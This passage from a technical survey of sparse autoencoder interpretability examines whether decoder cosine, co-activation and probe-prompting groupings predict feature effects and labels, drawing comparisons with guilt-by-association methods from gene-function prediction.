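where $z_t$ is the target's activation and $\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]$ is its average on tokens where the state and update features are both active. Suppose the target averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.4 when the state feature is active, 0.6 when the update feature is active and 2.9 when both are. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4. If the two features' contributions simply added up, the average with both active would be 0.9 and the score would be 0.

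The causal test removes what the update feature adds to the MLP output, on tokens where the state and update features are both active. Droste and colleagues then encode the altered residual stream again and compare the target's new activation, $\tilde z_t$, with the old one:

$$A=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t\mid s,u]}{\text{std}(z_t)} .$$

They count an effect as strong if $A$ is at least 2 or at most −2. In the example, if removing the update feature lowered the target's average from 2.9 to 1.4, $A$ would be 3.

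Droste and colleagues' search produced 199 million candidate triples, and their filters for frequency and co-occurrence left 262,735. Of these, 38,125 (14.5%) had strong causal effects. They did not test the rejected candidates, so we can't tell how much better than chance the selection was. The selection also favoured triples whose target changed when they subtracted the whole MLP output, so it did not rely on co-activation alone.

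The cutoff for a strong effect is easier to reach for rare features. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens and always with strength $a$, its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These SAEs keep 100 of 33,024 features active on each token, so the average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens. Such a feature reaches the cutoff if it changes by 11% of its usual strength, while a feature that fires on 10% of tokens has to change by 60%.

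The test also doesn't show that the state feature matters, because it removes only the update feature and doesn't compare the results with tokens where the state feature is inactive. In a smaller experiment that partly addresses this gap, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature in each of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update features. This strongly affected the update feature in 91.9% of the pairs. State features can therefore influence what the MLP writes, though the percentage would probably be lower in a random sample of pairs.

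### Does decoder cosine predict effects?

Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosine between layers but dropped it after unpromising early results, for which they give no scores. They suspected that the organisation of the residual stream might change from layer to layer, so that a direction would not keep the same meaning.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, had more success with decoder cosine in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the closest decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries, for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. They call these matches predecessors.

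Laptev and colleagues first checked whether a feature's predecessors were active on the same token. Features with different active predecessors had clearly different cosines, and they conclude that cosine is a good proxy for correlated activation. But the most common result in Gemma was that none of a feature's three predecessors was active. They suggest that some features activate sporadically or that the matches are wrong.

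The causal test was to remove the active predecessors of 13,106 active features from layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest. When a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them, and some features stayed on even then.

This shows that the closest direction is a better guess than the others near it, but not that cosine adds much to co-activation as a predictor. Laptev and colleagues removed only predecessors that were already active, and did not compare them with active features that had low cosines. The shared starting seed of the Gemma Scope dictionaries may also have made the matches closer. Active predecessors were rare in attention, and Laptev and colleagues suspect this is because they trained their own SAEs for it.

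Droste and colleagues' data allow a more precise test, since we can treat decoder cosine as a classifier. Suppose we predict a strong effect whenever the update and target features have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

| | Strong effect | No strong effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosine of 0.7 or more** | 2,254 | 957 | 3,211 |
| **Cosine below 0.7** | 35,871 | 223,653 | 259,524 |
| **Total** | 38,125 | 224,610 | 262,735 |

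Of the triples above the cosine cutoff, 70.2% have strong effects (the precision), nearly five times the overall rate of 14.5%. But they make up only 5.9% of all triples with strong effects (the recall). Below the cutoff, 13.8% of triples still have strong effects, almost the overall rate. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a strong effect, but a cosine below the cutoff barely lowers the chance of one.

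Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raises recall to 10.2% and reduces precision only slightly, to 66.2%. We could also accept a triple if either the state feature or the update feature has a high cosine with the target. At a cutoff of 0.7, this rule misses 88.0% of the strong triples. It still misses 62.1% at 0.4, which is eleven standard deviations above the chance level for Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions.

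These recall figures cover only triples that passed the co-occurrence filters. Features with similar directions that never fire together don't appear in the data, so the 70.2% precision is for cosine and co-activation combined. The triples also aren't independent, because one pair of update and target features can appear with many state features.

Decoder cosine predicted causal effects better in Gemma-3-4B than in Pythia. Droste and colleagues used public SAEs for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma. They tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples and found strong effects in 12,139 (40.5%). In 53.6% of these strong triples, the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both other features, compared with 88.0% in Pythia. With a cutoff of 0.4, the Gemma share fell to 18.9%.

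They also ranked triples by cosine alone. The 30,000 with the highest cosines between update and target included 68.2% of the strong triples they had found. The 30,000 with the highest cosines between state and target included only 13.8%. If both lists came from the same 231,198 candidates, a random 30,000 would include about 13.0%, so the state feature's direction barely helped to identify strong triples.

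It isn't clear why the results differ between models, because model size, layer and SAE type all changed, and the Gemma test covered only the top of the list. Droste and colleagues list these as open questions, along with the effect of their filters, and describe the Gemma result as qualified support. They tested only MLP updates, so their results don't cover features that act through attention.

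### The target's encoder determines the effect

We can work out from Droste and colleagues' procedure why decoder cosine misses so many strong effects. Removing the update feature subtracts $z_u d_u$ from the residual stream, where $z_u$ is the feature's activation and $d_u$ its decoder direction. The target's SAE then reads the altered stream with an encoder direction $e_t$. Ignoring any rescaling of the SAE's input, the target's encoder score changes by exactly

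$$-z_u\,(d_u\cdot e_t).$$

The target's decoder direction doesn't appear in this expression. The natural geometric predictor to test would have been $d_u\cdot e_t$, which has the same form as the connection between two transcoder features. Droste and colleagues compared the effects only with decoder cosines, so their result is evidence against predicting effects by comparing two decoders, but not against predicting them from weights in general. The result fits Liu and Deng's view of a feature as a pair of directions.

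In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target had the decoder direction $(1,\,0)$ and the encoder direction $(1,\,-1.33)$. An update feature that writes $(0.8,\,0.6)$ has a decoder cosine of 0.8 with the target but doesn't change the target's encoder score. One that writes $(0,\,-1)$ has a decoder cosine of 0 but raises the score by 1.33 per unit of activation.

Competition between features can turn a small change in score into a large change in activation. A TopK SAE sets a feature's activation to zero when its score falls below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 3.0 and the target feature's score falls from 3.05 to 2.95, its activation falls from 3.05 to 0.

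Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. This changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features entering or leaving it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%.

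Li's SAEs keep 16 or 32 features active and Droste and colleagues' SAEs keep 100, so the rates may differ. Still, some of the strong effects in Pythia may come from a target feature crossing the TopK cutoff. Averaging over many tokens would remove isolated jumps, but not repeated jumps by a target that is often close to the cutoff.

Such jumps may also have little to do with the model's behaviour. Li tried to predict how removing a feature would change the model's preference between the correct and incorrect form of a verb. Allowing features to enter and leave the selection made predictions of the next SAE's activations much more accurate. But when Li wrote those predicted activations back into the model, the average error in predicting its preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the original selection and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li tested only one task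 and one pair of SAEs, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a large change in an SAE feature means a large change in the model.

### Directions that match but never fire

The encoder also determines whether a feature fires. According to the abstract of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, up to 77% of the features with a close decoder match in a degraded SAE had a match that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 9% in a well-trained SAE. These numbers come from artificial data with known true features, and the 77% is misleading.

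The experiment used a small network that had to represent 32 features in eight dimensions. The network dropped ten and represented the other 22 well. The experimenter then trained SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations. The well-trained SAE could have four features active at once, and the degraded one could have 13. For each true feature, the experimenter found the closest decoder direction and presented the feature alone 500 times.

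In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 closest matches never fired, which gives the 77%. But only one of those 17 had a cosine of at least 0.90, the experiment's threshold for a match. After retraining with the same settings and stricter control of numerical rounding, 18 of the 22 features had a match above 0.90, and three of those matches never fired (17%). In the well-trained SAE, all 22 features had such a match, and two of the matches never fired (9%). The degraded SAE's results are also unstable, since an average of only about 11% of features met the threshold in the earlier runs, compared with 18 of 22 after retraining.

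The experiment also ignored the sign of the cosine, so a direction exactly opposite to the true feature counted as a perfect match. All five matches that never fired in the retrained SAEs were of this kind. The network had stored some features as opposite pairs on a single line, and the SAE had learned one direction for each line.

For example, one SAE feature fired every time true feature 1 was present. True feature 8 pointed almost exactly the other way, so it gave the SAE feature a negative score, and the encoder set the SAE feature's activation to zero. Removing the SAE feature had no effect on feature 8. But adding the negative of the SAE feature's direction raised feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

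With a signed cosine, these five pairs would score close to −1 and wouldn't count as neighbours. The retrained SAEs therefore contain no clear case of a feature that has the right decoder direction but never fires. One borderline case had a cosine of 0.924, and whether it counted depended on which build of the software ran the experiment. The experiment doesn't show how often a TopK encoder fails to select features with good decoder directions.

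Real models are much harder to test because nobody knows their true features. The same author wrote prompts for 83 concepts and estimated a direction for each in GPT-2 Small. Only seven concepts had an SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines between 0.30 and 0.70. Borrowing a label from such a feature would be a bad idea even when it is the closest match.

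Decoder directions did much better for a selected group of features in Llama Scope, where the direction alone was usually enough to guess both a trigger and an effect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) identified 2,872 features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. All of them fired on that token at least once in 4,096 passages, and removing the feature lowered the token's score in 88.3% of cases. However, firing once is a low standard, and these features are unusually clear cases, with only about 90 per layer.

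### The best predictor varies between models

Researchers can also combine signals that take little compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used decoder geometry, co-activation and other statistics to predict what happens when a feature's decoder direction is added to the activations. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models and measured whether a feature changed the output in the same way in different contexts, and how many later features it disturbed relative to its effect on the output.

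The combined statistics predicted both better than a feature's frequency or typical strength alone, although the advantage was weaker in Gemma-2-2B. The most useful statistic varied by model. It was how densely other decoder directions surrounded the feature's own in GPT-2 Small, and encoder geometry in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-70M, a feature's direct effect on the vocabulary best predicted how much it disturbed later features.

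Duan's predictions are about single features, so they don't show that neighbours have similar effects. Predictions about neighbours might well depend on the model too, so anyone who finds that decoder cosine works in GPT-2 should check it again before using it in Gemma.

### What neighbours in other layers reveal about labels

Although Balcells and colleagues set out to study links between layers, they also found mistakes in labels. They looked for pairs of features with highly correlated activations but different descriptions from GPT-3.5, and then read the text that activated each feature most strongly. These are their three examples:

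| Label of the earlier feature | What it fires on | Label of the later feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding or cushioning | "pad" and "pads" | Objects with flat surfaces | 0.991 |
| A geographical location | "ria" | The term "ria" | 0.992 |
| Names followed by a country or position | "aur" | The word "aur" | 0.998 |

Copying the later feature's label would have corrected the second and third mistakes but not the first, where neither label mentions the word "pad". The correlation also can't show which of two conflicting labels is wrong, so Balcells and colleagues had to look at the text to find out.

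They also used labels to set their cutoff for a match. One of them looked at random pairs with similar scores, judged whether the two labels meant the same thing, and raised or lowered the cutoff accordingly. The resulting cutoff was a correlation of about 0.95. Below that, the two labels could have very different meanings. One pair with a correlation of 0.76 has the labels "technical terms and jargon" and "musical elements", although either label may be inaccurate.

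Some features match through several layers even at a correlation cutoff of 0.95. Balcells and colleagues found a chain of six features in layers 0 to 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between consecutive features. One label mentions the word "panic", while others describe fear, distress or "a sense of urgency or crisis". At most layers, however, more than half of the features had no match above the cutoff in the next layer, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

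Features linked in a chain of decoder matches can differ in meaning. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-12 feature labelled as mentions of London back through earlier layers and found matches related to fashion. Earlier researchers had noticed that strongly amplifying this feature made the model write about fashion, design and exhibitions. The label described what activates the feature but not this effect. The feature's decoder neighbours in earlier layers gave a clue to the effect.

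## Do groups of similar features behave as their label says when they are changed?

A correct label should let us predict what happens when we change the features it describes. If two groups are correctly labelled "Texas" and "California", suppressing the first and boosting the second should change the answer to the Dallas question from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as it did with Lindsey and colleagues' hand-made groups. An entity-swap test repeats this for many pairs of states, so it can measure how often such labels correctly predict the new answer.

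The appearance of "Sacramento" is stronger evidence for the label than the loss of "Austin". Damage to almost any part of the circuit could remove "Austin", whatever that part represents, but very few changes would produce "Sacramento".

### Grouping features by how they respond to a few prompts

Testing many pairs requires groups for many prompts, and making those by hand would take far too long. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, proposed forming the groups automatically. Birardi and Paulo revised the paper in 2026 and added the swaps. Both versions use Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder, and the method has four steps:

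1. Build an attribution graph for one prompt and keep the features with the most influence on the answer.
2. Have a language model list the concepts involved and write a short probe prompt for each. For Delaware, these include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".
3. Record how strongly each feature fires on every token of the probes.
4. Use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, and put features with the same role and name into one supernode.

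Each feature gets its label from its own responses, not from other features. The swaps test whether features with the same label also act together.

The record from step 3 is the feature's activation signature. It includes the token on which the feature peaks in each probe, how often that token is the same, and whether it is a content word ("Texas") or a function word ("is", "the"). It also includes a sparsity ratio,

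$$\frac{\text{peak}-\text{mean}}{\text{peak}},$$

which is high when the feature fires on only a few tokens. For strengths of (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) on five tokens, the mean is 2 and the ratio is 0.8. For (8, 6, 10, 7, 9), the mean is 8 and the ratio is 0.2.

The rules then sort features into four roles. The cutoffs below come from the first version and the examples from the second, apart from "say capital", which is in the first:

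| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Main cutoffs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same word every time | Same peak in at least 80% of probes | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | High confidence on content words | A feature for "Hopper", "painting" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Fires across much of the sentence | Median sparsity ratio below 0.45 | A "(capital) related" feature |
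| Say X | Peaks on a function word before X | Function-word peak in at least half of probes, layer 7 or later | "Say capital" |

The "say capital" feature in layer 20 fires mostly on "is" and "the". Its highest activation, 63.3, comes just before the word "capital", whereas a feature that detected the word would peak on "capital" itself. To name such a feature, the program searches for the nearest content word, going forward from "is" and backward from "of".

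The rule infers the label "Say capital" from where the feature fires, although the label seems to describe the feature's effect. A feature that marked the start of any definition might peak in the same places without promoting "capital". The rule also depends on a list of English function words, and when Birardi applied it to a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the groups made no sense.

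Other names can be too narrow. The "Hopper" feature fires most strongly on the painter's surname (21.4), but it also reaches 10.1 on "paintings" in a probe that doesn't mention him. But sometimes the method improves on an existing label. It renamed a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled "AssemblyCulture" to "(texas) related", and the feature's strongest example is a Texas government document.

A name can also change with the prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland and found 15 features that were named "say Austin" in the first and "say Sacramento" in the second. A better permanent label might be "say the state capital". Across all pairs of states, 76.6% of the features shared by two graphs kept their name, and 16.2% changed to a corresponding one, as in this example. The other 7.3% got unrelated names. For books, the unrelated share was 39.7%, although Birardi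 and Paulo suspect that their program had trouble matching literary names.

The four roles are also coarse. When Birardi and Paulo used clustering algorithms to divide about 8,000 features by their signatures, the algorithms selected between 8 and 13 groups. The dictionary role in particular seems to combine two different kinds of feature.

### What "geometric" meant in the first version

Before there were any swaps, Birardi compared the method's groups with two "geometric" alternatives on a prompt about Michael Jordan:

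| Measure | Probe prompting | Cosine clustering | Layer adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-token consistency | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Activation similarity | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette score | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

Cosine clustering compares features' activation vectors, which record how the features fire, so it is closer to co-activation than to decoder geometry. Layer adjacency groups features that are in nearby layers and have similar influence on the answer. Neither alternative uses decoder directions, so these results are not evidence against decoder cosine.

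The first two measures also favour probe prompting. Peak-token consistency is the share of a group's members that peak on the group's most common peak token. Probe prompting names many features after their peak token and then groups them by name, so its groups score well on this measure partly by construction. Activation similarity has the same problem in a milder form, because the roles also come from activation patterns.

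The low score for cosine clustering is harder to explain. It came last on activation similarity by a wide margin, even though it groups features by the cosine between their activations. Perhaps the clustering and the measure used different activation data, or the clustering worked badly. Its silhouette score was also negative, so it was a weak method to compare against in either case.

Probe prompting's groups were less compact than those from layer adjacency but more compact than those from cosine clustering, so Birardi's description of them as less compact than geometric groups holds only for layer adjacency. Layer adjacency scores well almost automatically because it groups features by position. The results come from a single prompt, and Birardi presents them as descriptive, without significance tests.

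### Swapping states, authors and founders

The 2026 version tests the groups by changing them. The prompts about states have the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with a different city for each of the 50 states. Swapping each state for each of the other 49 gives 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo multiplied the original state's features by −2 and the new state's features by 20, and let the model continue the text.

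There are groups for three parts of the question: the city, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried swapping all seven combinations of the three, and searched for a better boosting strength when a swap failed. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation, even as a partial match such as "Mark" for "Mark Zuckerberg".

They compared the groups with two controls. The first used random features from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer. The second ignored labels and took the most influential features in each graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. Besides states, they tested the authors of books, the founders of companies that make certain products, and the first names of painters:

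| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups, all parts at default strength | Labelled groups, best result per pair | Random features, best result per pair | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did much better than both controls for states, books and products. (In the comparison with influence-matched features, the products score is 50.0% instead of 41.7%, for no obvious reason.) For paintings, the influence-matched control covered only 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those, and the difference from the control could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

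The 72.8% for states is the share of pairs for which at least one of many attempts worked. The labelled groups were tried in seven combinations, each at the default strength and a tuned one, while the random features were tried in three draws at two strengths. The random results are also inconsistent. At the default strength, the average random draw succeeded in 4.6% of cases but the best of several attempts in only 0.7%, which is impossible if the same scoring rule applied to both.

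If a single attempt succeeds 4.6% of the time, fourteen independent attempts would succeed at least once for 48% of pairs. The safest comparison is therefore one attempt each at the default strength. In that comparison, the labelled groups succeeded for 31.4% of pairs and random features for 4.6%, which is still strong evidence that the labels for states capture something about what the features do.

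These controls don't test whether probe prompting is the best way to form the groups, because Birardi and Paulo didn't run the swaps with groups based on decoder cosine or with groups based on causal profiles, such as ADAG's clusters. Either kind might do as well or better.

### What the failures reveal about labels

Some groups had accurate trigger labels but little useful effect. In the test on books, the prompt names a character and asks for the author. Swapping only the character group succeeded in 8.9% of cases, while swapping only the book group succeeded in 63.3%. Swapping the book and author groups together succeeded in 66.7%, but adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. The character features mostly encode the input text, and boosting features for a character who isn't in the prompt seems to disrupt the answer.

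A failed swap is therefore weak evidence against a trigger label. "Katniss Everdeen" may be a good description of when a feature fires even if boosting that feature doesn't make the model name her creator. In one successful swap, Birardi and Paulo replaced the groups for Holden Caulfield's book and author with those for Katniss Everdeen's, but didn't swap the character groups. The model then gave "Suzanne" (Collins) a probability of about 95%.

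In other cases, the label was right about the topic but too broad to predict the effect. When Birardi and Paulo replaced the Vermont features with the "Kansas" features, the model produced "Kansas is Hutchinson", which names a city in Kansas but not its capital. They suggest that the "Kansas" features represent the state's cities in general. When the prompt asked for the founder, replacing the Windows features with the Oculus features made the model favour "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset.

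Other failures had more to do with the strength of the change. A swap from Indiana to Arkansas produced the meaningless string "tonode" at a strength of 20 and "Little Rock" at a strength of 5. If Birardi and Paulo had tested only the default strength, they would have wrongly attributed the failure to the label.

The swaps removed the original answer much more often than they produced the new one. With the default settings, the labelled groups removed the original state's capital in 92.8% of swaps, and random features did so in 83.4%. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. Checking only that "Austin" disappears would therefore seem to support almost any label.

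A successful swap doesn't show whether the label fits each feature in the group, and neither do the tests of ADAG's clusters. Birardi and Paulo tried swapping in Facebook for each of six starting companies by boosting only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of Facebook's 67 features, at four strengths. None of these swaps worked, although some swaps with all 67 features did.

### Comparison with groups made by people

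Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with a public set made by a person for one prompt, the one about Dallas. They replaced each of the other 49 states with Texas. The automatic groups produced "Austin" at least once for 40 of the 49 states, and the human groups did so for 38. A difference of two states on a single prompt is too small to favour either set.

However, attempts with the human groups boosted far fewer features, an average of four compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups. The person had apparently found a few features that produce most of the effect, which also makes the human labels more informative about individual features.

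Birardi and Paulo also shuffled the names among the human features, so swapping the "state" group, for example, might change features from another group. Swaps with shuffled names never produced "Austin". This suggests that the names matter, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the shuffled groups had less than a third as much influence on the answer.

A mistake in an early version of the experiment provides better evidence. Birardi and Paulo had meant to test the most influential Dallas features as one unlabelled set, but the program sorted them by probe prompting's labels and tried the seven combinations. With the top 200 features, at least one combination succeeded for 82% of the states. After they corrected the mistake, boosting all 200 together succeeded for 2%. Seven attempts at that rate would succeed for at most 14% of states, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the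 difference. The labels helped by separating the useful features from those that interfered.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to describe features and group them. The model bases each description on five texts that activate the feature and on the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then groups the descriptions in three passes. In the first, it proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features. In the second, it assigns the remaining features to these supernodes, adds a new one if necessary, or leaves a feature ungrouped. In the third, it merges duplicates, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

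The instructions strictly require separate groups for "X" and "say X" features, because the two have different effects. In the Dallas example, boosting a "Texas" group should help the model reach "Austin", but boosting a "say Texas" group should make it answer "Texas". One feature on this prompt fires on the names of states and promotes the word "governor". It can't join a group for governors themselves, even though both labels contain that word. Features that suppress a word need a third group, since they have the opposite effect from "say X" features.

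Patel and colleagues' rule has a better basis than the one in probe prompting, because they give their model the tokens that a feature promotes. But they also tell it to treat the activating texts as the main evidence, so it may still mistake a feature that fires before a word for one that promotes that word.

The instructions also cover words with several meanings. A feature for "capital" in the financial sense was active on the Dallas prompt. The language model should put such features in a group called "capital (general)", separate from features for capital cities. That name is convenient in this graph but would be a poor label for the feature elsewhere, because it leaves out finance.

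In the comparison with human groups described earlier, random groups scored 22.1% on the test with feature descriptions and 54.7% on the test with text excerpts, far below both the human and the automatic groups. The human and automatic groups differed in their level of detail. On a French prompt about which season follows spring, the program formed a "say summer" group, while the human annotators had a broader group for words about times of year. Only the "say summer" label predicts which answer the group should promote.

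Patel and colleagues tested their labels causally by changing the group of features for the intermediate state or country in their capital-city prompts. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. The second result is more convincing, for the same reason that a swap is more convincing when it produces a new answer. However, they didn't replace one state's group with another's, so the test shows that these groups help with the answer, but not that each is specific to the state in its label.

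A label can also fit a group well without describing what the group does. Lindsey and colleagues had found that models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, almost none of the automatic labels described anything like this. Of 1,885 supernodes, 65% were named for visible tokens, such as "plus sign", and another 29% were named for numbers the model might output. Only 12, about 1%, had names that described a step in the calculation.

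On 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the test with feature descriptions, probably because features described as "digit 4" are easy to recognise as a group. But that label is almost no help in understanding how the model carries a digit.

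## How well do labels transfer between neighbours, and how can that be tested?

Label transfer can be measured directly by hiding the labels of some features, predicting each one from the feature's neighbours, and repeating this with every similarity signal. No published study seems to have done this with two or more signals. Suvorikova and colleagues put decoder, activation and causal similarity into one framework, but left agreement between natural-language labels out of scope. The closest to a direct measurement is a baseline used by Li, Guo and colleagues, which copied the label of the feature with the largest inner product. It covers only one signal, so it can't show whether another would have predicted labels better.

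### Do nearby features have similar labels?

In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to examine how the cosine similarity between features corresponds to similarity of meaning. They built an interactive tool, the SAE Semantic Explorer, and loaded it with about 65,000 Gemma Scope features from each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, along with their Neuronpedia labels. They describe their aim as quantitative validation, but they report only examples and no correlation.

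The tool starts from a list of concepts, such as the 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories in the THINGSplus dataset. For each concept, it uses a text-embedding model to retrieve the features whose labels have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the concept. This cutoff applies to the text embeddings, not to the angle between decoder directions. The tool then groups the retrieved features into small overlapping "balls" according to the cosine between the features' own vectors, and links two balls if they share a feature.

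In one ball, three features concern music albums, so a label could pass between them. Another contains features for sugar, honey and bees, a sensible chain of associations from food to animals, but "honey" would be a bad label for a bee feature. Grouping also varied with depth, as features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and formed clearer groups in deeper ones.

The oddest example is a search for "fox", which in layer after layer retrieved features related to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Copying either label to the other feature would be a mistake, unless the "Fox News" label is itself wrong and the feature really responds to the animal or to the bare word. Balcells and colleagues found labelling errors in a similar way. Yan and colleagues don't say which explanation is right here, but they name the quality of automatic labels as a key limitation.

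The tool selects features by their labels, so it also leaves out any feature whose label resembles nothing on the concept list. Someone could measure the missing correlation from the same public data, without the concept list, by comparing each feature's label with the label of its nearest decoder neighbour and with that of a random feature from the same layer.

Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test across layers. They paired the features of two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries one-to-one so that the decoder directions matched as well as possible, then used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the paired features' labels were. In neighbouring layers, paired features had more similar labels when the SAEs were trained on the residual stream than when they were trained on MLP outputs. This fits the idea that labels partly transfer between features with similar decoder directions, but the result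 can't separate geometry from co-activation, because features that match across neighbouring layers often fire on the same text and the labelling model may have received many of the same passages for both.

Steering experiments test, without using feature labels, whether neighbours share effects. A typical steering method scores features by how differently they behave on two sets of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and adds the directions of the top scorers to the model's activations. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, replaced some of the selected features with neighbours that had high cosine similarity to the top scorers, and scaled each neighbour's strength by that similarity. The average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons (two models, four scoring methods and three tasks). The median gain was only 1.2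 percentage points, and 7 of the 24 gains were not statistically significant. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

Decoder neighbours probably share some of their effect. But Liu and colleagues drew the neighbours from a pool of features that already scored fairly well on the same task. Their results are much weaker evidence about neighbours chosen only for their decoder similarity, which is how we usually choose them when we borrow a label.

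### What biologists found when they tested guilt by association

Biologists have been predicting gene functions from neighbouring genes for much longer, and have learned that a good score can be misleading. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis divide the task into three parts: a scheme of possible functions, an algorithm that assigns them, and a network of associations between genes. Two genes can be associated because they interact or because their profiles are similar. The same distinction applies to features, which can be joined by an edge or have similar causal profiles.

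Genes with many functions also tend to have many links. An algorithm that ranks these genes near the top for every function will often be right, even if none of the links is informative about the function in question. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2013) attribute a significant part of the apparent success of guilt by association to this kind of confounding. They also blame the field's reliance on standard lists of annotations as the answer key.

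*Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks* mentions a striking case. On a task of picking out disease genes, a ranking by number of functions alone beat GeneMANIA, a well-known program that combines several gene networks. The ranking gives gene $a$ the score

$$s_a=\sum_{i:\,a\in T_i}\frac{1}{|T_i|\,(n-|T_i|)},$$

where $T_i$ is the set of genes with function $i$ and $n$ is the total number of genes. With 1,000 genes, a function that 10 genes share adds about 0.0001 to the score, 25 times as much as a function that 500 genes share. The score is the same whatever function or disease we want to predict, so it can't contain any specific knowledge.

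In their paper arguing that guilt by association is the exception, Gillis and Pavlidis also found that the few interactions carrying most of the functional information have properties that can't be reliably related to the rest of the network. A high score on held-out genes therefore doesn't show that a typical link is informative.

The same thing could easily happen with features. Suppose we test 1,000 features, and 100 of them have a near-copy in the dictionary whose label is also right for them 95% of the time. For the other 900, the neighbours' labels are right 20% of the time, which is no better than the control. The overall success rate is 27.5%, which looks like a modest improvement across the whole dictionary, although 90% of the features gained nothing. Plotting success against similarity or repeating the test without the closest pairs would reveal this.

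### A hub control for features

A feature can also appear in too many neighbour lists. Dense features do so under raw co-activation counts, and decoder geometry also has hubs, such as the GPT-2 feature that was the closest match for eight different concepts. When labels are predicted from neighbours, a hub's label influences the predictions for many features.

Hubs may also have worse labels than other features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

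$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right].$$

Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features were less interpretable than the rest and more often had near-duplicates by decoder direction. These features also matter a lot for what an SAE represents. The ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some. Features with many near-duplicates will tend to appear in several neighbour lists, though dominance is a different property from appearing in many lists.

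A hub control is a guess that uses only how common or well connected a feature is. It comes in two versions, because we can ask about labels in two directions:

- If we ask which label a feature should get, the control gives it the most common label among features in the same layer that fire about as often.
- If we ask which features belong to a topic, the control ranks them by how many neighbour lists they appear in, and gives the same ranking for every topic.

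If neighbours supply the right topic for 45% of features and the control does so for 30%, the neighbours have fixed 15 of the control's 70 errors per hundred features, or 21%. This measures what the neighbours add much better than the 45% does.

*State of the interactomes* applies the second version to genes. For each function, it hides the label on a fifth of the genes that have it, scores the rest of the network by neighbour voting, and compares the result with a ranking of genes by number of links. It repeats this until every fifth has been hidden once.

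Shuffling the network gives another control. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* counts how many of a protein's neighbours have a given function, then rewires the network at random 2,000 times while keeping each protein's number of links. If $n$ is the real count, and $\bar n$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the random networks, the usual measure is

$$z=\frac{n-\bar n}{\sigma}.$$

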